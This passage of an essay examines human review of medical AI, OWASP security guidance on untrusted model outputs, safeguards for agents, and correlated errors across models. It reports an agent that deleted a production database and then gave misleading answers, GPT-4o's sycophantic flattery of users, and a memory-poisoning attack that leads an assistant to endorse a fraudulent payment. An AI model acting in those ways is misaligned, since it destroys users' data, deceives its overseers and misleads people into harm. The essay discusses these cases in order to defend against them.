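Removing the reviewer also removes the person legally expected to be in charge. As epocrates points out, regulation and liability both assume a supervising human, and payment systems have no category for care without a clinician. Axios reports that the FDA has considered assessing medical devices that use generative AI much as physicians are evaluated. Liability for the devices' errors remains largely unsettled, even though Utah is already piloting AI prescribing. This is a good reason to settle who pays for errors before a hospital uses an autonomous system, but it is not evidence that a reviewer makes care safer.

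The objection about unusual cases applies to the accuracy claim itself. Price cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospital where its developers built it, but failed at other hospitals. It had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that doctors still matched or beat AI in a few studies, including on cases with atypical features and on intermittent atrial fibrillation.

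Average accuracy can hide such failures. A model that is right in 900 of 1,000 cases might get 760 of 800 ordinary cases right (95%) but only 140 of 200 unusual ones (70%). The hypothetical doctor in the table would worsen the results on the ordinary cases and improve them on the unusual ones. This supports Rajpurkar and Topol's case allocation, but only if there is a reliable way to identify the unusual cases. A model that has learned the wrong features may treat an unusual case as ordinary.

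Someone also has to notice when an autonomous system malfunctions. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment suggesting that doctors find this difficult. Doctors see one patient at a time and can't compare thousands of cases as a hospital can. The paper's discussion argues that hospitals and developers may be better placed to find malfunctions at scale.

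Price proposes that experts audit random samples of a system's work. This should catch common faults, but finding rare ones requires very large samples. If a model makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 cases, a random sample of 300 has about a 74% chance of containing none. Auditors would need roughly 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of including at least one, and they would still have to recognise it. Hospitals can also watch for rises in deaths or readmissions, but these appear only after the fault has harmed patients. So a hospital needs a better way of finding faults before it removes its reviewers.

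### Judging review by what happens to patients

If Emanuel and colleagues are right, a policy aimed only at overreliance can hurt patients. A doctor who rejects a correct cancer diagnosis delays treatment, and that delay can be as deadly as accepting a wrong "all clear". Underreliance is also easier to overlook. In the 90% column of the table, a hospital that counted only the errors its reviewers fixed would record 28 successes per 1,000 cases. The 45 correct answers that reviewers made wrong would look like ordinary human mistakes or go unnoticed.

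Doing better on a measurable step of care, such as diagnosis, does not necessarily help the patient, as Ranji warns in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD, on "Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians"*. In a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, an AI system improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans but did not affect how often treatment failed. The trial tested AI as an aid to clinicians, so it doesn't refute the claim about AI working alone. Ranji's standard, whether patients benefit, applies equally to autonomous AI and to the human review that is supposed to make AI safe.

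A direct test would compare outcomes for similar patients when a model decides alone and when a doctor can overrule it. Emanuel and colleagues concede that liability, regulation and payment rules currently limit such tests in live care. Rules written on the assumption that a doctor supervises therefore make it harder to find out whether supervision helps. Insulin dosing is one of the easier places to start, because clinicians can set firm limits and blood sugar readings soon show whether the dose was right.

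## The case for treating every model output as untrusted

Security engineers assume that some of the input to a program will be wrong or hostile, so they design the program to limit the harm any one bad input can do. Many of them now want organisations to treat language model outputs the same way. A website checks what every visitor types into a form even though nearly all visitors are harmless, and a hospital can likewise check every draft from a model it considers excellent. The case for checking doesn't depend on whether the doctor or the model is more accurate, because some outputs will be bad either way.

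Much of the guidance comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose ranked lists of software risks many security teams use as a baseline. When OWASP (2026) announced the latest edition of its list for language model applications, the list's founder, Steve Wilson, said that security must assume AI will sometimes fail and put enforceable controls on what the AI can access, decide and do. The edition, which the security company Invicti quotes in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), advises engineers to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and instead build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when someone fools the model.

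### From "Overreliance" to "Misinformation"

In 2023 OWASP listed overreliance ninth in its Top 10 for LLM applications. The first version of *LLM09* defines it as letting systems or people "depend on LLMs" for decisions or content with too little oversight. The definition concerns how a model is used, so a hospital that let one write discharge notes unchecked would be overrelying on it even if every note were correct.

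Under the revised wording of OWASP's *LLM09*, harm follows when a model "produces erroneous information and provides it in an authoritative manner" and people or systems trust that information without confirming it. The entry now requires an error, as does the definition that Liu and colleagues use. Both wordings cover systems as well as people, so a program that acts on a false answer also counts. In one of the entry's scenarios, an attacker feeds misleading material to a newsroom's model, knowing that the newsroom will publish the output.

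The 2025 edition dropped overreliance as a separate risk. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* calls it "a related issue" that makes false output more damaging, and says it occurs when "users place excessive trust in LLM-generated content" and fail to verify it. The definition no longer mentions systems. OWASP's 2023 remedies began with reviewing outputs and checking them against outside sources, whereas the 2025 entry lists two ways of making the model more accurate before it turns to checking. That order suits a problem in the model, but it gives less prominence to the organisation that acts on the answer.

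The 2025 entry states that harm can occur without an attacker. In one scenario, a company offers a medical chatbot without making sure it is accurate enough, and patients who are harmed successfully sue.

OWASP widened its definition of misinformation again in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* summarises it as output that seems "credible enough to influence a human decision, automated workflow or an agent action". The definition once again covers false output that misleads programs as well as people, and the entry rose from ninth place to seventh.

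Misinformation rose in OWASP's ranking because OWASP had started to consider recorded incidents as well as its members' opinions. According to Invicti, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data counted for a quarter of the ranking, and a vote of practitioners counted for the rest. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the incident data, the widest gap on the list. Invicti thinks many teams still picture a person reading a chat window, when a wrong answer may now trigger an action in another program.

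That is plausible, but incident counts are a rough measure of danger. Prompt injection, which the practitioners ranked first, would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP says this is because teams work hard to prevent it, so fewer successful attacks reach the databases. By the same reasoning, misinformation may rank high in the incident counts partly because few teams defend against it. The counts also don't show how much harm each incident did.

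### Agents and the people who approve their actions

OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the list with examples from early deployments. Two of the list's entries split the subject of the 2023 entry between them.

*Agentic Security* (2026), a set of slides by Sotiropoulos, defines cascading failures as what happens when "a single fault or malicious event propagates across interlinked agents". In its example, a detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and start shutting down parts of the network, so the defences cause an outage without any attacker. SC Media reports that in such systems a compromise can spread faster than people can reason about it, so a reviewer at the end of the chain may catch it too late.

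The definition of "human-agent trust exploitation" involves an attacker who exploits a user's excessive trust to obtain an unsafe or fraudulent approval. In Sotiropoulos's example, someone plants a false entry in an assistant's memory. The assistant then sends a finance worker a message that it has verified the policy requirements and a supplier payment is safe, and the worker approves the fraudulent payment. If the same message had resulted from an error rather than an attack, it would fit better under misinformation in OWASP's other list.

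In this scenario, the attacker wants the worker's approval, which supporters of human oversight treat as a safeguard. Auth0's *How to Fix Five Critical AI Agent Security Risks* reports that OWASP describes the agent as an untraceable "bad influence" on a person who then performs the final, audited action. The audit would show that an authorised employee approved the payment. Sotiropoulos still recommends approval for individual actions, along with narrow permissions and other controls that work even if the person is wrong.

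### Believing an output and running it

OWASP distinguishes overreliance from improper output handling, which means passing a model's output to another program without adequate checks. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body that lists overreliance as a separate vulnerability, gives the example of someone who asks a model about a suspicious email, gets the answer that it looks safe, and clicks the link. The person has believed a false answer even though the software worked normally.

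OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* describes a chat tool that turns ordinary requests into database commands. A user asks it to delete every table, the model writes the command, and the database runs it. The model made no factual error, since it wrote what the user asked for. The fault is that nothing between the model and the database checked whether the user was allowed to delete anything.

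Dangerous code and false statements need different checks. A filter that removes dangerous code from a model's output will let through the sentence "no known allergies", which may be fatal to a patient if it is false. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's page on output handling distinguishes that problem from overreliance, which it says is about people trusting accuracy. But the Centre's own definition of overreliance also includes systems that treat an output as correct. This wider definition is more useful in a hospital, where pharmacy software may act on the allergy line before anyone reads it.

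The centre advises treating outputs as "suggestions, not facts" and sorting uses by risk. Drafting generic text is safer, while legal decisions, changes to security settings and anything involving sensitive data need more care. The centre also advises against letting an output trigger an email, a payment or a script without checks.

### What each control stops and misses

Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend that hospitals use several independent layers of security, so that the failure of one does not compromise the whole system. If three checks each miss one fault in ten and their misses are unrelated, only one fault in 1,000 gets past all of them. This protection depends on the checks being independent, because a false allergy entry that all three rely on would get past every one.

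**Checking against an authoritative source** catches invented facts. A search of a legal database would have exposed the fake citations in the Avianca case before the lawyers filed their brief. But a search only confirms that a cited case exists, and a lawyer must still read it to check whether the model described it correctly. The source must also be independent of the model, so a hospital cannot verify a patient's allergies against a record that the model wrote last month.

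Strict output formats restrict what the next program will accept. An ordering system might require a drug from the hospital's list, a number, a unit and a frequency, and reject everything else. This stops made-up drugs, missing units and stray instructions in free text, but it doesn't catch a wrong number entered in the correct field. Requiring a value can also lead the model to guess, so the format should allow "unknown" and the system should send those cases to a person.

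**Least privilege** means giving a program only the access its task requires. A discharge assistant, for example, might be allowed to read one patient's record and write drafts, but not sign them. The hospital's software has to enforce these limits, because an attacker may get the model to ignore a written instruction. Goh and colleagues propose a gate that checks, before each action, whether the model has permission to take it. Harm is still possible within the permitted task. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* warns that an agent can work as designed and still take steps that a person would probably not approve, for instance because its permissions were too broad.

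**Limits on amounts or doses** cap the damage from a single action even when nobody knows the output is wrong. A payment assistant with a £500 limit cannot send £50,000 in one transfer, but it can send £499 a hundred times. Sotiropoulos therefore also recommends throttles and rate limits to restrict how much an agent can do in a given time.

**Reversible actions** give people time to discover a mistake. Software can hold an email for ten minutes before sending it, or archive a file instead of deleting it. Like backups, these measures help only if someone notices the mistake. Sotiropoulos recounts an incident on the coding platform Replit in which an agent deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers instead of reporting the deletion. When an action can't be reversed, such as giving a patient a dose of medicine, the other checks have to come first.

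**Logs that record where a claim came from** help people find other errors once one is discovered, though they do little to prevent the first. If each line in a medical record includes the model version that wrote it, the text it drew on and the name of the person who approved it, a hospital that finds one false allergy entry can search for others from the same source. The log would also show that the finance worker approved the payment based on a planted memory entry. The surrounding software must write the log, since an agent's own account of its actions may contain the same errors as its other output.

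**Being able to work without the model** lets an organisation switch it off. Microsoft says that administrators can disable or restrict agents built with its tools if concerns arise. A hospital can only do this if staff can still write orders and find records by other means, and have practised doing so. Otherwise they are likely to keep a suspect model running because stopping it would also stop their work. Even with a practised alternative, being able to switch the model off doesn't protect against faults that nobody suspects.

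### A medication order

Goh and colleagues give the example of an assistant that drafts discharge instructions and prepares medication changes, which a clinician must approve before the patient's medication list changes. A hospital might add a dose limit to this system.

A woman with rheumatoid arthritis is leaving the hospital, and her specialist wants her to take 15 mg of methotrexate once a week. Arthritis patients take this drug weekly, and taking the same dose every day can kill them. The hospital's ordering software rejects any methotrexate order for arthritis above 25 mg in one dose. The table shows what happens to several faulty drafts of her order under this limit alone and with a second limit of 25 mg per week.

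| What the model drafts | Limit per dose | Limit per week |
|---|---|---|
| 150 mg once a week | Blocked | Blocked |
| 15 mg every day | Passes | Blocked |
| 25 mg once a week | Passes | Passes |
| 15 mg once a week, although her kidneys are failing | Passes | Passes |
| 15 mg once a week, for the wrong patient | Passes | Passes |
| No methotrexate order at all | Nothing to check | Nothing to check |

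The limit per dose catches the tenfold error but misses the daily order, which adds up to 105 mg a week. Neither limit catches a dose that is two-thirds too high but still within the normal range. Failing kidneys clear the drug more slowly, so a normal dose can become toxic, and only a check against her latest blood results would catch this. To catch an order for the wrong patient, the software would have to compare the order with the diagnosis. To find the missing order, it would have to compare her orders with the medicines she was taking when she arrived.

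The limit can also depend on the model. Doctors use much larger doses of methotrexate for some cancers than for arthritis, so the software needs the diagnosis to choose the right limit. If the model fills in the diagnosis and writes "lymphoma" for a patient with arthritis, the software won't apply the arthritis limit. The software should take the diagnosis from a part of the record that the model cannot change.

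A limit on each order also does not cap the total across orders. If a fault raised the dose from 15 mg to 25 mg for 400 patients, all 400 orders would pass. The hospital might notice by comparing this month's average dose with last month's. Someone tampering with the model could keep each dose just below the limit.

The clinician's approval is the last check, and the limits change which drafts reach it. If 20 of 1,000 drafts are faulty and the limits block 12 of those, the clinician reviews 988 drafts with 8 faulty ones, or about one in 124 instead of one in 50. The remaining faults are the plausible ones, so checking becomes both harder and less rewarding, and people tend to stop checking under those conditions. Still, a clinician who approves everything would let through 8 faulty drafts instead of 20. To do equally well without the limits, the clinician would have to catch 12 of the 20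 alone.

### Outputs that no program can check

The main objection to this approach is that much of what people want from a language model can't be checked mechanically. Software can tell that 150 is more than 25, but it can't reliably tell whether a two-page summary of a long medical history omits something important, or whether a diagnosis is right. For such outputs, the security guidance usually relies on human review. The Isle of Man centre advises checking answers that affect safety with a qualified person or trusted source, and OWASP's 2025 entry recommends that organisations train reviewers to avoid overreliance. Goh and colleagues call human review of high-impact actions the most critical layer. If reviewers tend to miss errors, the approach is weakest for the outputs that depend most on their review.

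Security engineers can reply that they can limit an output's consequences without proving it true. A hospital might let a model's diagnosis trigger a blood test but require a confirming result before anyone starts chemotherapy. It could also require every statement in a summary to link to a line in the record, so that a program can confirm the line exists and a doctor can read it in seconds. This would expose unsupported statements, though not omissions. If an error would be irreversible and no independent check exists, the consistent position is to keep the model out of that decision.

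Emanuel and colleagues would point out that a rule that blocks wrong outputs will also block some right ones, which builds underreliance into the software. If the methotrexate limits stopped 12 faulty orders and 60 sound ones, doctors would get used to overriding the limits, and some patients would wait for treatment they needed. Goh and colleagues propose their layers in a viewpoint article without testing them on patients, so the article has no data on this trade-off. A hospital could measure it by running the limits silently for a month and counting the orders they would have blocked.

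The reply is also more convincing for actions than for beliefs. A payment or a prescription has to pass through software that can stop it. But once a doctor has read that a patient's chest pain is probably muscular, no permission setting can remove the idea, and it may affect which questions the doctor asks next.

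## The case that the danger lies in everyone using similar models

If a doctor wrongly attributes a patient's chest pain to a strained muscle, a colleague may notice the mistake. The colleague is less likely to notice if the doctor got the idea from a language model and the colleague asks the same model. The model may be more accurate than either of them, so it is sensible for both to rely on it, but then neither is well placed to notice when it is wrong.

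*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses "algorithmic monoculture" to mean many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy the whole harvest if every field contains the same crop.

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each see one patient with the same rare condition, and each model has a 1% chance of misjudging it. If every hospital uses a different model and the models' faults are unrelated, about 10 hospitals will get it wrong, and the number will almost never exceed 25. If they all use one model, there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 get it wrong and a 99% chance that none do. The average is 10 errors either way, and each hospital's own risk is 1%, so no hospital can see the difference in its own results.

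A thousand errors at once are worse than the same number spread over time if hospitals depend on each other, for instance when patients go from one to another for a second opinion. But a thousand identical failures are also easier to notice than ten scattered ones, and the developer can fix them all with one repair.

### A better tool that leaves everyone worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that monoculture can do harm even when the shared tool works normally. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or an algorithm that one vendor sells to both. The algorithm is more accurate than the recruiters, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the recruiters make independent mistakes. The firms pick in random order, and each hires its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

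The theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's top choice must be better on average than its second choice. Second, a firm that picks after its competitor must do better when the competitor chooses less accurately. Under these conditions, however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm is better off using, whatever the other does, even though both would do better if neither used it.

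Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 points to a firm. A recruiter ranks the best one first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. In one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse, where a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order, the firms can expect these results:

| | Average value of a firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 6.21 |
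| Only one uses the algorithm | 6.36 with it, 6.15 without it |
| Both use the algorithm | 6.17 |

Each firm gains by adopting the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both adopt it, the average hire across the two firms falls from 6.21 to 6.17. The average hire improves from 7.14 to 7.33 for the firm that picks first but drops from 5.27 to 5.00 for the firm that picks second, because the second firm has to take the runner-up from the list its competitor has already used. Its own recruiter would have assessed the remaining candidates afresh and might have spotted a good one whom the algorithm underrated.

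The loss in this example is under 1%. Kleinberg and Raghavan give another in which it is about 4%, and they show that under some assumptions about ranking errors, sharing an algorithm makes no difference or helps. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring model and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The theorem also depends on competition, since two firms cannot hire the same person. Two hospitals can both make the same correct diagnosis, so sharing a more accurate model doesn't cause this kind of loss.

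### Failing the same person everywhere

The stronger worry in medicine is that a patient will get a wrong answer wherever they go. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, measured this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If three lenders each wrongly reject 10% of good applicants, and their errors are independent, all three would be expected to reject one good applicant in 1,000. If all three instead reject 20 in 1,000, the ratio is 20.

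Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems built from shared components will fail the same people more often, even if the systems are not identical. To test this, they trained sets of models for different prediction tasks on loan records and US census data. In some sets, they trained every model on the same people's records, and in others they trained each model on a separate batch of the data. The models that shared records generally had more failures in common, but error rates were almost identical in both cases, so a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed the difference.

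Sharing a large base model had mixed effects on how much models' failures overlapped. On celebrity photographs, models trained from scratch on that data shared more failures than models built on CLIP, a large image model. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that CLIP's much more varied training data kept the models built on it from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs. For text, failures overlapped most when developers left the base model unchanged and trained only a small addition to it. These models were tiny by current standards, so the results are better evidence of how shared failures arise than of how common they are today.

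Some shared failures come from what the data leave out. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, asked whether someone with a single dataset can train several models that rarely all fail on the same case. If a model fails on a case because of chance events during training, a retrained version may get it right. But if the dataset contains nobody from some small group, every model trained on it may fail that group. A random sample of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no one from a group that makes up one person in 1,000. With 5,000 records, the chance is 0.7%. So a hospital worried about patients with a rare disease may gain more from a model trained on additional records than from a second model trained on the same ones.

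### What a second model adds

Suppose two models each err at rate *e*, and their errors have correlation *r*, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that the models always fail together. The chance that both are wrong about a case is

*e*² + *r*·*e*(1 − *e*).

The first term is the chance that two unrelated errors coincide, and the second is the extra overlap from the correlation. If each model is wrong 10% of the time, the results are:

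| Correlation *r* | Both wrong | Second model wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

Suppose a hospital uses the second model to check the first on 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a doctor looks into every disagreement. The first model makes 100 errors. The second model disagrees with 90 of them if the two models' errors are unrelated, but with only 45 if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

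The correlated pair also looks more reassuring because its models agree more often, on 910 questions instead of 820. But 55 of those shared answers are wrong, instead of 10. A shared answer from this pair is therefore wrong about 6% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the unrelated pair and 10% for a single model. The second model still helps, but a doctor who treats its agreement as an independent opinion will trust the answer too much.

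When a question has more than two possible answers, two models can both be wrong and still disagree, so a user who compares their answers can see that something is wrong. The usefulness of comparing them therefore also depends on how often they give the same wrong answer.

### How similar the mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using two public collections of multiple-choice results. The first contained 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. The second covered 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, and the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

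If the 60% figure also held for the pair of models above, whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, 33 of their 55 joint errors per 1,000 questions would pass the check. If their errors were unrelated and their wrong choices random, about 3 errors per 1,000 questions would pass.

Random choice is a low baseline, however, because writers of multiple-choice tests try to include tempting wrong answers. Even people who had never met would agree on wrong answers more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others. Their figures show that a second model is a weaker check than it would be if models guessed at random, but they don't show how much of the overlap comes from shared training rather than from the questions.

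The comparison between pairs of models is more informative because all the pairs faced the same questions. Models made more similar errors if they came from the same company or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these factors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

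Shared errors also distort tests in which one model grades another. A grader that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company. A hospital that used one model to audit a related one could therefore overestimate the audited model's accuracy.

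*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) tested each of seven models on 64 trading scenarios in a simulated financial market. The researchers removed the part of each trade that a simple response to mispricing would explain, then measured how similar the rest was for each of the 21 pairs of models. Pairs of more capable models behaved more alike. Whether the two models came from the same company made no statistically significant difference.

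This partly conflicts with Kim and colleagues, who found a company effect on multiple-choice questions. Both studies found an effect of accuracy, so that result is better supported. Twenty-one pairs drawn from only seven models are too few to rule out a modest company effect.

Averaging the decisions of many models removes their unrelated errors but not the errors they share, no matter how many models there are. In the trading scenarios, Ross and colleagues estimated that these shared errors made up about half of a single model's unexplained variation.

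They then tested how similar behaviour affects a whole market. Each simulated market contained copies of one model alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models received accurate information about an asset's value, adding more of them brought the price closer to that value. In another version, every model also read eight comments in each round claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. With only models trading, they sold when they should have bought, and the average pricing error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders.

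The result illustrates how the same similarity can help or harm, depending on whether the shared information is true. It is weaker evidence about monoculture, because everyone received the same false comments in favour of trading on the lower value. Different models might have made the same mistake, and the experiment included no market with a mix of models that could have tested this. The nearest equivalent for hospitals is a mistaken guideline that every model looks up, and buying models from several companies would not fix it. A team of agents built on similar models can also fail together inside a single organisation, a risk that Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) call "monoculture collapse" in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*.

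### Whether people pick up the shared errors

Similar models do little damage if the people who consult them still make up their own minds. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for signs that people don't, using data from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability of future events. Spiro also put 568 questions with known outcomes to three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, averaging three models reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

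The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' faults have in common. Spiro measured error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If three excellent forecasters give an event a 20% chance and it happens, each has an error of −0.8, although none of them did anything wrong. Surprises like this push the correlation up. They affect human forecasters too, so the gap between people and models is more informative than the 0.77.

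To see whether the models had influenced people, Spiro examined 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The volunteers' combined forecasts moved in the models' direction, but they also moved towards the truth. Once Spiro accounted for the movement towards the truth, the remaining shift towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

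This is weak evidence against the idea that shared errors automatically spread to people. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting a real effect of the size Spiro estimated. The volunteers were also much better forecasters than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. The "after" forecasts were the first ones recorded from February 2023 onwards, when ChatGPT was only a few months old, and the models used for comparison came out later. These conditions are very different from those of a busy doctor in 2026, whose model may be more accurate than they are.

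Spiro also compared the subjects on which people and models tended to be wrong. The two patterns were already similar before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the models had learned common human biases from their training data. The comparison covered only five subject areas, so it is weak evidence. If the finding holds, a person who has never used a model may still make the same error as the model, and the model's matching answer would then make the error harder to notice.

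### Faults that reached many users at once

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, that made it sycophantic, or too ready to agree with and flatter people. The model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Late on 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's instructions to reduce the problem. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, a process that took about 24 hours.

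OpenAI had tested several changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. People in a small trial liked the new version, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing the new version.

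The episode is good evidence that a fault can reach a huge number of people within two days, but nobody has a good measure of the harm it did. OpenAI's two accounts don't say how many people received bad advice or acted on it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, describe changes to ChatGPT that destabilised some users, but the first signs reached OpenAI in March, before this update. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), which compares novices using a sycophantic model with novices using one that corrected them, notes that the full impact of sycophancy on users is still not well understood.

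A sycophantic model confirms whatever mistaken belief each person brings to it, so its errors vary between users instead of being one wrong answer repeated everywhere. Two users with opposite beliefs may both be told they are right. They could discover the inconsistency by comparing answers, but each sees only the model agreeing with them.

Faults can also come from the systems that run a model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One, which began on 5 August, sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in those weeks had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Anthropic began deploying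 a fix on 4 September. Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes, and the complaints were hard to interpret because many other users noticed nothing.

Claude Code got worse again in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in its products. LeadDev lists them as a lower default reasoning level from 4 March, a bug from 26 March that made the model discard its earlier reasoning, and an instruction from 16 April that limited how much the model wrote between actions. Anthropic had resolved all three by 20 April. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and warnings from security professionals about dangerously degraded code, but did not count the faulty programs that people went on to use.

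In each case the provider changed something after people had learned how far to trust the product. A hospital that tested a model carefully in February can have well-calibrated trust in it then and still be overrelying on it in April, after the provider has changed it. Every other hospital using the model would be in the same position, and all of them might be unaware of the change.

### What variety costs

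Different hospitals could use different models, but this usually means that some must use a worse one. Suppose the best model is wrong in 5% of cases and the next best in 8%. If every hospital uses the best model, a patient who seeks a second opinion has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer both times, assuming the model always answers the same way. If half the hospitals switch to the other model, the average error rate rises to 6.5%. For a patient who consults one hospital of each kind, the chance of two wrong answers falls to 0.4% if the models' errors are unrelated, but only to about 3.4% if the errors have a correlation of 0.5.

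The switch therefore harms patients who see one doctor in order to protect those who see two, and it protects them only weakly if the models fail on similar cases. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they simulated a job market. Employers did best when they used the latest models from several companies, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of models picked at random. When all employers used the same model, more applicants failed to get an interview anywhere. But in a version of the simulation where each employer filled one job, successful applicants got jobs they liked better.

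No single hospital has much reason to choose a less accurate model for the benefit of the whole system. Ross and colleagues suggest that getting hospitals to do so may require coordination, and that regulators should test how models behave together as well as one at a time. Some of this testing would take little extra work. Kim and colleagues point out that public leaderboards often test many models on the same questions, so they already hold the data to calculate which models fail together.

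A different kind of check may offer more independence than a second model. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and a doctor is wrong on 20%, but their errors are unrelated. Out of 1,000 answers from the model, the doctor would disagree with 80 of the 100 wrong ones. A second model with the same error rate as the first, and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, would disagree with only 45. The doctor would also disagree with 180 of the 900 right answers, compared with 45 for the second model, so someone would need a reliable way to settle the disagreements, such as a blood test. The doctor also has to answer before seeing the model's answer, because automation bias would otherwise make their errors more alike.

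## Do people notice when the model is wrong?

A doctor who reviews a model's answers protects patients only from the errors the doctor catches. In experiments with planted errors, people missed a large share of them, though specialists usually missed fewer. Errors were far more common in these experiments than in ordinary use of a good model, so the results are hard to apply to a clinic.

### A trial with trained doctors

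*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in Pakistan, is the most direct test of doctors using a language model. All 44 physicians had taken a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to judge their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations alongside their usual references. Half of the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

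Under the scoring in the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Akhtar and colleagues, 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, findings that supported or opposed each one, their top choice and sensible next steps. Those given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

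The unadjusted gap between the two averages is only 11.6 points. An adjusted difference estimates what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects, such as experience or the mix of cases they completed. With 22 physicians in each group, one group can easily be slightly stronger by chance. If the group with flawed advice would have scored 2.4 points higher than the other with the same advice, the errors would have lowered its average by 14.0 points but left a gap of only 11.6. Such an imbalance would also explain why adjustment widened the gap in correct top diagnoses from 14.4 points to 18.3.

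Both figures understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation, because they average over six cases and only three contained errors. If the physicians given flawed advice did as well as the other group on the three cases without errors, they scored about 62% on the three with errors, a loss of 23 points before adjustment and 28 after. By the same reasoning, they still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with errors, compared with 90.5% for the group given sound advice.

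Some of those correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never looked at the bad advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. If the rest were right about 90% of the time, the physicians who consulted it were right in only about half of the flawed cases. This estimate is rough because physicians who chose not to consult it may have differed in other ways.

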